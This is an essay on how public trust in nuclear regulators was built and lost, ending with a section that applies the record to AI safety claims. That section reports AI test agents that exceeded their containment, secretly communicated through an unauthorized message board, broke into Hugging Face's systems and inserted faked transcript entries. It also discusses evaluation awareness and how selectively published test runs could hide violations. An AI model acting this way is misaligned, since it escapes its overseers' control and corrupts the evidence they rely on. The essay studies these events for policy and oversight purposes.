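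Much of the reporting on residents' views relies on one campaigner. In The National's *Microsoft-backed Three Mile Island reboot meets data centre backlash* (2026), Eric Epstein, president of Three Mile Island Alert, said that almost all of the 440 public comments on the plant's use of river water had opposed it. His group is challenging the restart in federal court and disputes a state permit. He also objects to the federal loan and rising electricity prices. Governor Josh Shapiro supports the restart, although he tightened the rules for data centers that same week.

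People who oppose a project are much more likely to write to a regulator, so the 440 comments can't show what most neighbors think. The statewide poll that Constellation cited in 2024 is also a poor measure of local opinion, because it includes people who live hundreds of miles away. A survey within 15 miles of the plant, like those of 1979 and 1980, would be more useful than either. Epstein's complaints suggest that the survey should ask about water, prices and Microsoft separately from safety, because someone who trusts the NRC completely could still oppose the restart.

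### Whether trust in the NRC has moved

No published poll from 2025 or 2026 shows trust in the NRC rising or falling. The Gallup and Pew questions of 2025 did not mention the regulator, and most people have probably never heard of Executive Order 14300. Two informed observers, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance and Macfarlane, predict that a loss of independence, or even the appearance of one, could do great damage.

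Bisconti's 2023 survey came before these changes, so a pollster could use it as a baseline by repeating her question with the same wording. It would also help to ask whether people think the NRC can refuse a reactor that the President wants, because that part of the agency's reputation is the most likely to have changed.

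## Which practices made nuclear safety evidence credible, and which undermined it

The eight cases since 1979 come from two countries and involve several regulators. They can be compared by who produced the safety evidence, whether other people could check it, and how bad news came out.

| Case | Who produced the evidence | Who could check it | How bad news came out | What happened to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
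| Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | The utility, then NRC staff at the plant | The NRC, but not reporters or residents | Slow corrections by the utility, two false alarms from the NRC | In 1980, 32% of people 5 to 25 miles away called the NRC very reliable, and 6% the utility |
| Kemeny Commission, 1979 | The commission, from subpoenaed documents and sworn testimony | Readers of the report and the members' separate views | A published report | No before-and-after measure |
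| US reforms after the accident | Operators, NRC inspectors and INPO | The NRC and, from 2000, readers of its ratings; almost nobody outside the industry could check INPO | Official inquiries, after workers found the hole at Davis-Besse | No consistent series on the NRC |
| Japanese assurances up to 2011 | TEPCO and its contractors | NISA, which relied on TEPCO | A whistleblower, then the accident | The share who thought the rules sufficient fell from 19% (2007) to 9% (2011) |
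| Diet commission, 2012 | The commission, with legal power to demand documents | Viewers of its broadcast hearings | Public testimony and a published report | No before-and-after measure |
| The NRA since 2012 | Operators | The NRA, the courts and viewers of its meetings | Refusals, court rulings and disclosures by campaigners | Low in 2014 and 2020, as far as imperfect questions can show |
| Hamaoka, 2025–26 | Chubu Electric, which picked the results | The NRA, which saw only what Chubu had picked | An informant | No poll of local residents |
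| The NRC since 2025 | Operators and, increasingly, other government departments | Fewer NRC staff, and objectors with less time | Internal documents in the press, congressional auditors | No poll yet |

Routine review seldom uncovered the most serious problems. A contractor's former inspector exposed TEPCO's false reports, an informant exposed Chubu's, and repair workers found the hole at Davis-Besse. The NRA's staff noticed the rewritten rock descriptions at Tsuruga, but the altered text was in the material they were reviewing.

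The column on trust is the weakest. Only the Japanese figures of 2007 and 2011 come from the same question before and after an event, and that question was about the rules and did not name NISA. The cases also differ in too many ways to show what a single practice did to trust. Psychologists have tried to isolate such effects by changing one piece of news at a time.

### Why bad news counts for more

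In April 1992 the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues gave people 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant and asked how far each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management. Respondents rated each item as though it were the only one, according to the data record, Slovic's *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998). Bad news affected their trust more than good news did. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), Slovic developed from this the asymmetry principle, which holds that trust is easier to destroy than to create. He saw conflicts over risk as a side effect of a very participatory democracy in which technological and social changes were destroying trust, rather than as a result of public ignorance.

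Slovic published only the share of people who chose the most extreme answers. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) re-analyzed all the answers. On a scale from −7 to +7, the bad items lowered trust by 4.73 points on average and the good ones raised it by 3.07. There were only 103 respondents, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

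In Eiser and White's ranking of the individual items, a local board with the authority to close the plant raised trust most of the 26 good items. A government inspector on site came sixth and public access to the plant's records eighth, but regular public hearings came only 18th. Five years without problems came 14th and one year without problems 23rd. Operating according to the regulations came 25th, just ahead of giving money to local charities. Among the bad items, falsified records damaged trust most, more than drunken employees or a cover-up.

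People were reacting to imaginary news about a plant's managers, so the exact order may not hold for real news about a regulator. Still, they gave notably little credit for a clean record and compliance, the two things operators most often cite. Slovic attributed this to bad events being specific and visible while good ones are vague, and asked how many positive events one day of safe operation represents.

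Eiser and White sorted the items into single events and general policies. Good policies raised trust by 3.64 on average, compared with 2.50 for good events. Bad events lowered trust slightly more (5.10) than bad policies did (4.35). In a smaller follow-up, good policies raised trust almost exactly as much as bad policies lowered it. On this evidence, a regulator would gain more trust by announcing a standing rule, such as filming all its meetings with utilities, than by publicizing one good inspection.

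### What people already believed

The asymmetry may also come from the choice of subject. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and, like Slovic, found that bad news had the larger effect. But they explained this differently, suggesting that bad news fitted what many people already thought of the technology. People tend to accept news that agrees with their beliefs and to explain away news that doesn't. If so, Slovic's respondents may have reacted strongly to bad news because they already disliked nuclear power.

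Eiser and White tested this explanation directly. Their participants read about twelve events, six good and six bad, set in either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical industry. The bad events had the larger effect for nuclear power, but the good events had the larger effect for pharmaceuticals, which participants viewed less negatively. In experiments on food additives, good news about vitamins also outweighed bad news. Bad news therefore doesn't always affect trust more than good news, although it may still do so for an industry that people already fear.

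*New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports two surveys, one on nuclear power and one on the food supply, which found that people's responses to news depended on both the type of news and their initial trust. People who trusted the nuclear industry gained more trust from good news, and people who distrusted it found bad news more informative. The same inspection report could therefore widen the gap in trust between these groups.

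Surveys taken after real accidents show the same pattern. Eiser and two colleagues happened to poll people living about 16 kilometers from a nuclear plant shortly before the Chernobyl accident, and polled them again afterwards. Opinion moved modestly against nuclear power, and people's earlier views still largely predicted their later ones. Poortinga and Aoyagi found that about a third of people in Britain had a favorable impression of nuclear power in 2005, in 2010 and five months after Fukushima. They suggest that people in Britain blamed the accident on an earthquake and tsunami of a kind they did not expect at home.

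Lost trust can also return faster than the principle implies. *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* draws on European surveys in which British trust in the people managing biotechnology fell from 1996 to 1999, amid bad press, and then rose sharply by 2002. Japan's recovery after Fukushima looks slower, although the evidence here measures concern rather than trust. *Risk Perceptions and Amplification Effects over Time* (Hagen, Opejin and Pijawka, 2022) reports national surveys from 2013 and 2016. In 2016, five years after the accident, 31 percent of people in the northeastern region around Fukushima were still "very concerned" about nuclear safety, down from 41 percent in 2013. Elsewhere the share fell from 34 to 30 percent.

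### How long a concealment takes to repair

Slovic's remark about safe days is a point about evidence, which a calculation with invented numbers makes clearer. Suppose a citizen is 80 percent sure that her regulator is sound. She expects a sound regulator to have a quiet year, without accident or scandal, 99 times in 100, and an unsound one 95 times in 100, because accidents are rare even at badly supervised plants.

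Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, multiplies her old odds by the ratio of these two chances. Her odds start at 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4. A quiet year multiplies them by 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.042, which raises them to 4.17 and makes her 80.7 percent sure.

Now suppose a newspaper instead reveals that the regulator hid a safety problem. She thinks the chance of such a story in a given year is 0.02 if the regulator is sound and 0.30 if it is not. The story cuts her odds by a factor of 15, from 4 to 0.27, so she is now about 21 percent sure that the regulator is sound. She would need about 66 quiet years to multiply her odds by 15 and get back to 80 percent.

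Her trust recovers slowly because a quiet year would look almost the same under either kind of regulator. The calculation doesn't assume that she is vindictive or give bad news extra weight for being bad. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Belief after the concealment | Quiet years needed to return to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 21% | 66 |
| She thinks there may be an innocent explanation, so the chance of the story under a sound regulator is 0.10 | 57% | 27 |
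| Outside inspectors publish what they find, so an unsound regulator has only 70 quiet years in 100 | 21% | 8 |

The second row shows how someone with a favorable view of the industry might read the story, and why prior attitudes matter so much. The third row is more useful to a regulator. Outside inspectors do not make the scandal less damaging, but they make each year without reported problems real evidence of safety, because they would probably have found problems if there were any. Cutting inspections therefore also weakens that evidence.

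The model assumes that the regulator never changes. If parliament replaces it, the citizen can start again with a new estimate, provided she believes the new body really is new. Many people had reason to doubt that the NRC was really new in 1975, or the NRA in 2012, because both took most of their first staff from the bodies they replaced.

### Caution, competence and owning up

Eiser and White also studied how people react to mistakes by regulators or managers. They asked 64 people to rate how each of eight events at a nuclear plant would change their trust. The events involved detecting a real danger, correctly giving the all-clear, missing a real danger, or raising a false alarm. Each had two versions, one in which the plant's managers told the public and one in which they kept quiet.

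Whether managers judged the danger correctly made no significant difference to trust on average, but openness did. Average trust rose by 0.22 after open events and fell by 0.80 after closed ones. Trust also rose by 0.37 when managers treated a situation as dangerous, whether or not it was, and fell when they treated it as safe. The paper gives that fall as 1.96, but its other averages imply about 0.95, so 1.96 is probably a misprint.

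Managers gained more trust by shutting the plant down and warning residents because of a faulty alarm than by responding openly to a real danger. Trust fell sharply only when managers missed a danger and then concealed it. It fell much less when they publicly admitted ignoring corrosion that had led to a toxic release.

The NRC caused the two worst false alarms at Three Mile Island in 1979, yet residents later rated it far above the utility. One possible reason is that the NRC's mistakes were public and on the side of caution, while the utility had played down a real danger. Nobody tested this explanation on the residents, and the researchers warn that people will probably not tolerate several false alarms in a row.

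The result also bears on whether people trust experts for their competence or because the experts seem to share their values. Reviewing earlier surveys, Eiser and White group the qualities associated with trust into three: knowledge, concern for the public, and openness. People think that doctors and company representatives both know their subject but that only doctors act in the public's interest and speak frankly, which supports the values explanation. Evidence for competence comes from a 1981 survey in which people near Three Mile Island rated the chief engineer of the utility's parent company much higher than its officers, who presumably had the same interests as the engineer.

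Recent research has not settled how trust in authorities relates to perceived risk. Siegrist and Cvetkovich found in 2000 that trust went with lower perceived risk only where people felt they knew little about a hazard. A preregistered replication with 1,070 participants and 33 risks contradicted this. The replication's unplanned further analysis suggests that people may depend on authorities most when they feel unable to control a threat, which describes living near a reactor fairly well.

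Openness also seems to help in workplaces. *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations* (Conchie and Burns, 2008) surveyed 393 student nurses and found that open communication about risks at work was important for building trust in the people who managed them. It also found evidence of the asymmetry that Slovic described.

A Danish experiment complicates the advice that regulators should admit their failures. In *Damage control*, Aleksovska, Salomonsen and colleagues (2025) showed 1,568 people realistic reports of a regulator's failure, such as consumers falling ill from pesticides on broccoli or hackers stealing data from an unsecured hospital server. Depending on the version, the regulator then kept silent, made an excuse, justified its conduct, apologized, or accepted responsibility and promised action. In the control group's version, nobody asked the regulator to comment.

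When the regulator had been too lax, justifying its conduct worked better than silence in the food and banking cases, and promising action worked better than silence in the data and banking cases. Apologizing did not stand out among the responses. When the banking regulator had been too strict, no response made a significant difference. The two experiments are compatible because every Danish participant already knew about the failure, so the regulator could no longer choose whether to disclose it. Openness seems to matter most before someone else reveals a failure, and after that people seem to respond better to a justification or a promise of action.

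### Trust that regulators deserve

The Danish result is also uncomfortable, because a justification can raise trust in a regulator that has no good excuse. NISA's arranged speakers could have raised trust too. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that people should aim for well-placed trust rather than more trust, which means trusting those who deserve it and refusing to trust those who don't. A paper summarized on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) applies her view to regulation. According to the paper, a liberal state and business need "justified trust", which regulators earn by showing that they are trustworthy, and companies' displays of loyalty to an administration are no substitute for it.

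By O'Neill's standard, some losses of trust in nuclear regulators were improvements, including the one after the NRC's tapes from the week of the accident were published. In 2001, people near Davis-Besse who relied on its green ratings were trusting a regulator that was missing a serious problem. Eiser and White cite O'Neill for the related point that lost trust may become skepticism rather than distrust, which is safer for people who must cooperate with institutions they cannot fully check.

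In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill also argued that deception does more harm to trust than secrecy. INPO keeps its ratings secret but says so, so the public can decide how much weight to give a rating it can't see. NISA's arranged meetings were open, but they misled people who relied on what they saw there.

The objection to O'Neill is that regulators sometimes need trust whether or not they have earned it. In an emergency, families must decide within hours whether to follow an evacuation order. But if officials are wrong, following the order can hurt people, as it did in 2011, when some evacuees went where radiation was high. A harder problem for her view is that polls can measure how many people trust a regulator, but not whether it deserves that trust. Judging that requires examining the regulator, and in most of these cases nobody outside it did so thoroughly until after it had failed.

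Her argument suggests that a practice is valuable if the public would see something different under a sound regulator than under an unsound one. Quiet years are weak evidence because either kind of regulator can have them, and publicity campaigns fail the test because either kind can run one.

### Practices that did the damage

Four practices undermined safety evidence repeatedly:

- **Promising complete safety.** Any added protection then looked like an admission that the promise had been false.
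- **Letting the operator investigate itself.** MITI's first step in 2000 was to ask TEPCO whether TEPCO had falsified its reports.
- **Reviewing only the finished file.** The NRA's specialists never saw the earthquake waves that Chubu had thrown away.
- **Staging support.** Residents at NISA's arranged meetings could not tell what their neighbors thought.

A promise of complete safety does harm even if no one lies about a particular fact. The NRC made a milder version of this promise in 1975, when it published a comparison of the risks from reactors and lightning.

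### The practices ranked by their evidence

This list ranks practices by how well the record supports the view that they make safety evidence more reliable. The ranking is a judgment, and the practices in the middle are close to one another.

| Rank | Practice | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside investigators with legal powers | Uncovered the ignored Davis-Besse warning and the request by Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission that utilities write the excuse for not planning for long blackouts | Both inquiries came after the accident |
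| 2 | Protected whistleblowers | Exposed falsification at TEPCO and Chubu that reviewers had missed | Officials passed one informant's name to TEPCO |
| 3 | Published inspection results | Gave neighbors a record to check, and public reports on Davis-Besse showed who had agreed to the delay | Davis-Besse's own ratings were green |
| 4 | Open hearings | Helped to tighten the cooling rules in 1973 | Hamaoka's data passed through an open review |
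| 5 | Formal independence | The NRA refused Tsuruga | Surveys show no clear gain in trust |
| 6 | Admitted uncertainty | Experiments on open mistakes | Many neighbors of Three Mile Island still feared a dangerous dose or were unsure |
| 7 | One informed spokesman | Denton corrected a false alarm from his own agency | Nobody could check him against a second source |

Outside investigators rank first because they found documents that no resident, reporter or licensing board could have found. They depended on their power to compel evidence, since TEPCO's managers declined to talk to the private foundation that lacked it. A simpler form of outside review also worked before any harm was done, when Pennsylvania's governor had the Union of Concerned Scientists check the plan to vent krypton. In Slovic's experiment, too, the most reassuring item was an outside body with real power. No survey shows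 that either commission raised trust in a regulator, which is unsurprising given what they reported.

Whistleblowers have an equally good record of discovery but come second because whistleblowing depends on one person's courage. The record also includes only those who spoke. Chubu's staff raised objections for more than six years before one reached the NRA, and nobody knows how many other companies have employees who gave up. Rewarding employees for finding problems came fifth among the good items in Slovic's experiment, so protecting whistleblowers may be one of the few measures that improve both the evidence and the public's opinion of it.

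Published inspection results give the public evidence about safety every year, not only after a disaster, and they make a year without accidents stronger evidence that plants are safe. They rank below the first two practices because inspectors can report only what they notice, and at Davis-Besse they missed the corrosion hole in the reactor vessel head.

Hearings helped when outsiders could see documents and question witnesses under oath, as Daniel Ford's side did for a year and a half. Without those powers, hearings mostly let people watch. The NRA's filmed meetings are a great improvement on NISA's practice, but they could not reveal wave data that Chubu never submitted. Regular public hearings also ranked low in Slovic's experiment, which suggests that the public is not very impressed by them.

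The effect of formal independence is hard to judge because no country changed it without making other changes too. Within a few years, Japan gave the NRA a new legal status, stricter standards and better-trained inspectors, and any of these may explain why it rejected Tsuruga's restart. Legal independence also protects a regulator only while politicians respect the law, as Hanson's dismissal from the NRC shows. Stronger powers alone don't seem to win public trust. According to Brechner's *Study*, a summary of research in several European countries, people trusted regulators that could impose large fines slightly more, but the effect varied between countries.

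Experiments provide good evidence that admitting uncertainty helps credibility, but there is little such evidence from the field. The Kemeny Commission openly explained its estimate of cancer deaths, and the NRC plainly disowned the 1975 summary, but neither seems to have convinced many people. Candor is still useful because a regulator that hides its doubts risks the kind of exposure that did the most damage in the experiments. The evidence that candor prevents losses of trust is stronger than the evidence that it builds trust.

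Using a single spokesman comes last because the evidence for it rests on one man, Harold Denton, during one week at Three Mile Island, and only one of the two later polls hints at a lasting effect. Yukio Edano, the Japanese government's spokesman in March 2011, made an accurate statement about radiation, but it did not calm people. Denton had his own staff in the control room, whereas Edano's government was struggling to learn the state of the reactors from TEPCO.

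## What the nuclear record offers for public trust in AI safety claims

Companies that develop AI models supply most of the evidence that the models are safe, as operators do for reactors. The companies make claims about what a model can do, how it behaves and whether their safeguards would stop it from doing harm. Those claims came under much more scrutiny after July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were agents, carrying out long tasks on computers by themselves, and OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet. Some security experts had thought policymakers would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI" (Fortune, 2026).

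### Two reports on the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI investigated itself, with advice from outside firms and, according to Fortune (2026), oversight from its own Safety and Security Committee. It also invited in two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The two groups published separate reports on August 26.

| | Kemeny Commission | Diet commission | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
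|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the investigators | The President | The Diet | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Power to demand evidence | Subpoenas | The Diet's legal powers, on request | Its own records | None |
| Time | Six months | Seven months | About five weeks | Six days at OpenAI |
| What the public received | Report, members' separate views, hearing transcripts | Report and broadcast hearings | Report | Report, after OpenAI's redactions |

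Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, are unusually open about these limits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and agreed with them on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. They interviewed nine researchers but could not run the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from their report. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

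OpenAI also supplied the records, but the investigators tested whether these were complete. They had the messages that the agents had sent one another and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents at work. They picked 100 messages at random and, for each one, looked for the transcript that showed an agent writing it. From this they estimated that the agents in these transcripts had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. The NRA's reviewers had no second record to compare with Chubu's earthquake waves. Because both records in the AI case came from OpenAI, the test was better at catching accidental gaps than deliberate deception, but other evaluators could usefully copy it.

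Reading the transcripts was harder. Many ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found errors in its work, expected that others remained, and could not rule out that some of its analysis was deliberately misleading. The Kemeny Commission did not have to rely on a system involved in the Three Mile Island accident to analyze the evidence.

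The investigators also wrote that they worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and redacting it, though they stood by their conclusions. Their candor is a reason to believe them, but it also shows why subpoena power matters, since it would let investigators examine the next incident without the developer's invitation.

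OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits a failure much like the one before Three Mile Island. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, a team at the company saw an agent use an unauthorized message board and reach the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. Before Three Mile Island, the warnings from Davis-Besse had likewise stayed within Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC. To OpenAI's credit, it disclosed its failure within weeks, whereas the Kemeny Commission had to uncover the earlier one.

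OpenAI's account also makes a reassuring claim that nobody outside the company has confirmed. OpenAI monitors the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of misbehavior, but was not doing so during the tests that led to the attack. The company says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI reached this conclusion after it knew what to look for, and assessing how well the safeguards work was outside METR's and Redwood's remit.

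According to The Decoder, METR said in July that a thorough investigation would need the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts or working copies of the test environments, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar behavior. The investigators received the interviews and most of the transcripts, but not access to the main model or the training data.

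Others wanted the government to investigate. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* describes a coalition's letter asking for an independent inquiry supported by outside auditors. Arnold and Llerena, in a commentary quoted by Common Dreams, proposed a federal body modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can compel evidence. In November California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, as Japanese lawsuits forced TEPCO to do.

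### Embedded evaluators and resident inspectors

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a similar promise and spoke of "employee-like access". The idea resembles the NRC's use of resident inspectors, although UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared it to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks.

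Some evaluators should work inside AI companies, the argument goes, because outsiders used to see a model only when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such late tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo would gain work from this arrangement, but the facts support its argument, since the main model involved was never meant for the public. Testing a finished model also doesn't examine the company's monitoring or its response to bad behavior, both of which matter.

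| | NRC resident inspector | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspector | The NRC | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Access | The plant, its records and the control room | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, without customer data or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Any worker | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff, and others after OpenAI is told |
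| Publication | The NRC publishes inspection reports | No veto, narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| If the findings are bad | The NRC can shut the plant | METR can publish them | Apollo can publish them |

Anthropic moved first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The final terms therefore suggest that METR bargained well, but they do not apply to every evaluator. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's permission to publish.

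METR has six people at Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of examined practice. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. He is probably right about the scale, and even the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse, who were watching a much more familiar machine, missed the corrosion there.

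OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

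Several researchers thought this fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

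The rule about employees is the worst part of the arrangement, given how much the TEPCO and Chubu cases depended on whistleblowers. An OpenAI engineer with a similar worry would have to tell the company before talking to Apollo. Apollo did win a useful right to publish what it learns from employees if it can establish the point independently or if OpenAI formally confirms it, and to say publicly when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

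Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Mother Jones is harsher in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), though its parent organization is suing OpenAI. Both have a point about Goodfire, whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

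Funding is a problem for the other evaluators too. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. It and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in a partnership on evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation. The NRC solved this problem by charging operators mandatory fees, which they must pay even if they dislike the inspectors. If a developer can choose not to invite an evaluator back, the evaluator has a reason to soften its criticism.

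### The White House accord and INPO

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police". The companies agreed to have internal controls and outside auditors or evaluators, but no law requires them to keep the agreement.

The utilities founded INPO because one company's accident can damage all of them, a risk AI developers now share. But INPO judges every plant by common standards, while the accord leaves each company to find its own evaluators. The evaluators' terms already vary. METR can publish its findings about Anthropic on better terms than SecureBio can, and Apollo has different terms at OpenAI. A reader who sees favorable reports on two companies can't assume that the evaluators had the same access.

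The accord has had some effect. Anthropic mentioned it when announcing METR's access, and OpenAI said its four agreements supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may well be complying with the accord but objects that it cited this promise and left out Altman's stronger one, a substitution that voluntary promises allow.

INPO was also backed by a regulator, as at Peach Bottom. The accord has no comparable backing, so a company that ignored its evaluators would risk bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit. But INPO keeps its ratings secret, while several of the AI evaluators intend to publish. If they do, people in a country with AI developers may learn more from the accord than people near a reactor learn from INPO.

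### Audits and licenses

Illinois has passed a law on audits of AI developers. Companies cannot quietly drop a legal duty, as they could a commitment under the accord. But an audit is much weaker than a license. An operator must persuade the regulator before running a reactor, which Japan Atomic Power failed to do at Tsuruga. An auditor normally reports on what a company has done and leaves others to decide whether to act.

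An audit's value also depends on the standard the auditor applies. If auditors check only whether developers followed safety plans they wrote themselves, a company with a weak plan can pass easily. The Kemeny Commission's complaint about equating compliance with safety would apply more strongly here, since the NRC at least wrote the rules.

Licensing AI would raise its own difficulty, because regulators would have to decide which event requires a license. A license for public release would not have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A license for training would have covered it, but the regulator would have had to judge a model that did not yet exist. The NRC's separate construction permits and operating licenses were one way to handle a similar problem.

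### Tests that the developer runs

AI companies still do much of the safety testing internally, as Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Outside reviewers have often depended on what the developer chose to show them. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR used internal documents and written answers from the company, along with interviews with key employees.

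Hamaoka shows how a company can mislead a reviewer with results that are individually real. An AI developer could do the same with test results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model does something forbidden in 1 percent of its attempts at a task. A test of 100 attempts has about a 37 percent chance of showing no violations, because 0.99^100 is 0.366. If the developer runs five such tests with slightly different instructions, the chance that at least one shows no violations is 1 − 0.634^5, or about 90 percent. The developer could publish only that test, and the result would be real, but the model would still break the rule about 10,000 times in a million uses.

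A developer could do this without meaning to deceive, for example by deciding that the earlier tests were badly designed. An outside reviewer can guard against it by seeing a log of every run, which the NRA lacked at Hamaoka. METR's planned work at OpenAI includes sampling training and test records, which makes it a better safeguard than a review of the final report.

AI adds a difficulty that Hamaoka did not have. Unlike an earthquake simulation, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of tests and oversight affects what they do.

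The records can also be unreliable. In the Hugging Face case, agents had inserted small faked entries in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined. These were obvious experiments, and the investigators found no large deception. A developer could therefore pass on false evidence about its own model in good faith, whereas Chubu's engineers had to rig the evidence themselves.

### Where the comparison fails

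Engineers understand why a reactor melts. When the NRC's analysts made their mistake about the hydrogen bubble in 1979, colleagues could use known chemistry to correct it within a day or two. Nobody can yet calculate from an AI model's design what it will do in a new situation, so developers depend heavily on testing.

Reactor regulators also have decades of operating records, although these were thin when Rasmussen's team made its estimates in 1975. Probabilistic risk assessment depends on parts that fail at stable rates, but an AI model may be out of date within months. OpenAI could move on to another model before Apollo's four-month study there ends. The NRC took most of a decade to carry out the promises it made after Three Mile Island, which would be several generations of AI models.

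Common-cause failures are also harder to rule out, because thousands of copies of an AI model share the same faults. At OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack, so an estimate that treated each agent as an independent risk would have been badly wrong.

People who live near a reactor know who they are, and they can attend a hearing, answer a survey or, in Japan, press a governor to withhold consent. People at risk from an AI model may live anywhere, and Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's tests. No single agency regulates AI in the United States, so the public has no equivalent of the NRC to trust or distrust.

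AI also has an advantage over nuclear power, because the evidence about it is potentially easier to check. The records of an AI incident can include nearly every action the models took, and often their written reasoning, whereas engineers needed years to learn how much of the core had melted at Three Mile Island. Investigators can also rerun a model thousands of times if the developer lets them, which is impossible with a meltdown. This makes it more important to know who has access to the evidence.

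### The argument over nuclear-style rules

OpenAI's leaders once argued for treating AI like nuclear power. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models, and that month he and two colleagues proposed an international body for superintelligence similar to the IAEA. But in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. Companies have since moved back toward regulation, and Kumari reported in November 2026 that they were calling for independent assessments and more government oversight.

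The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued the opposite in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They wrote that the cost of building models was falling, so a government could not stop unlicensed developers, and that licenses would concentrate the industry in a few companies. Nuclear power differs on both points. Reactors are huge, expensive and easy to find, and most utilities were already local monopolies, so licensing did less harm to competition.

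Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that excessive caution held back nuclear power and fears it will do the same to AI. Devanney similarly complains that the NRC ignores society's need for cheap electricity. The argument deserves weight because delay can also hurt people. But high interest rates and falling demand for electricity also stopped many American reactors, and the Kemeny Commission thought that poor regulation would destroy public confidence in the industry.

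These objections are much stronger against licensing than against investigation. A body that could demand documents and testimony after a serious incident would not need to predict what a model will do or track down every small developer. It would have known whom to question about Hugging Face. But it could do little if the first accident were catastrophic, so it does not replace supervision beforehand.

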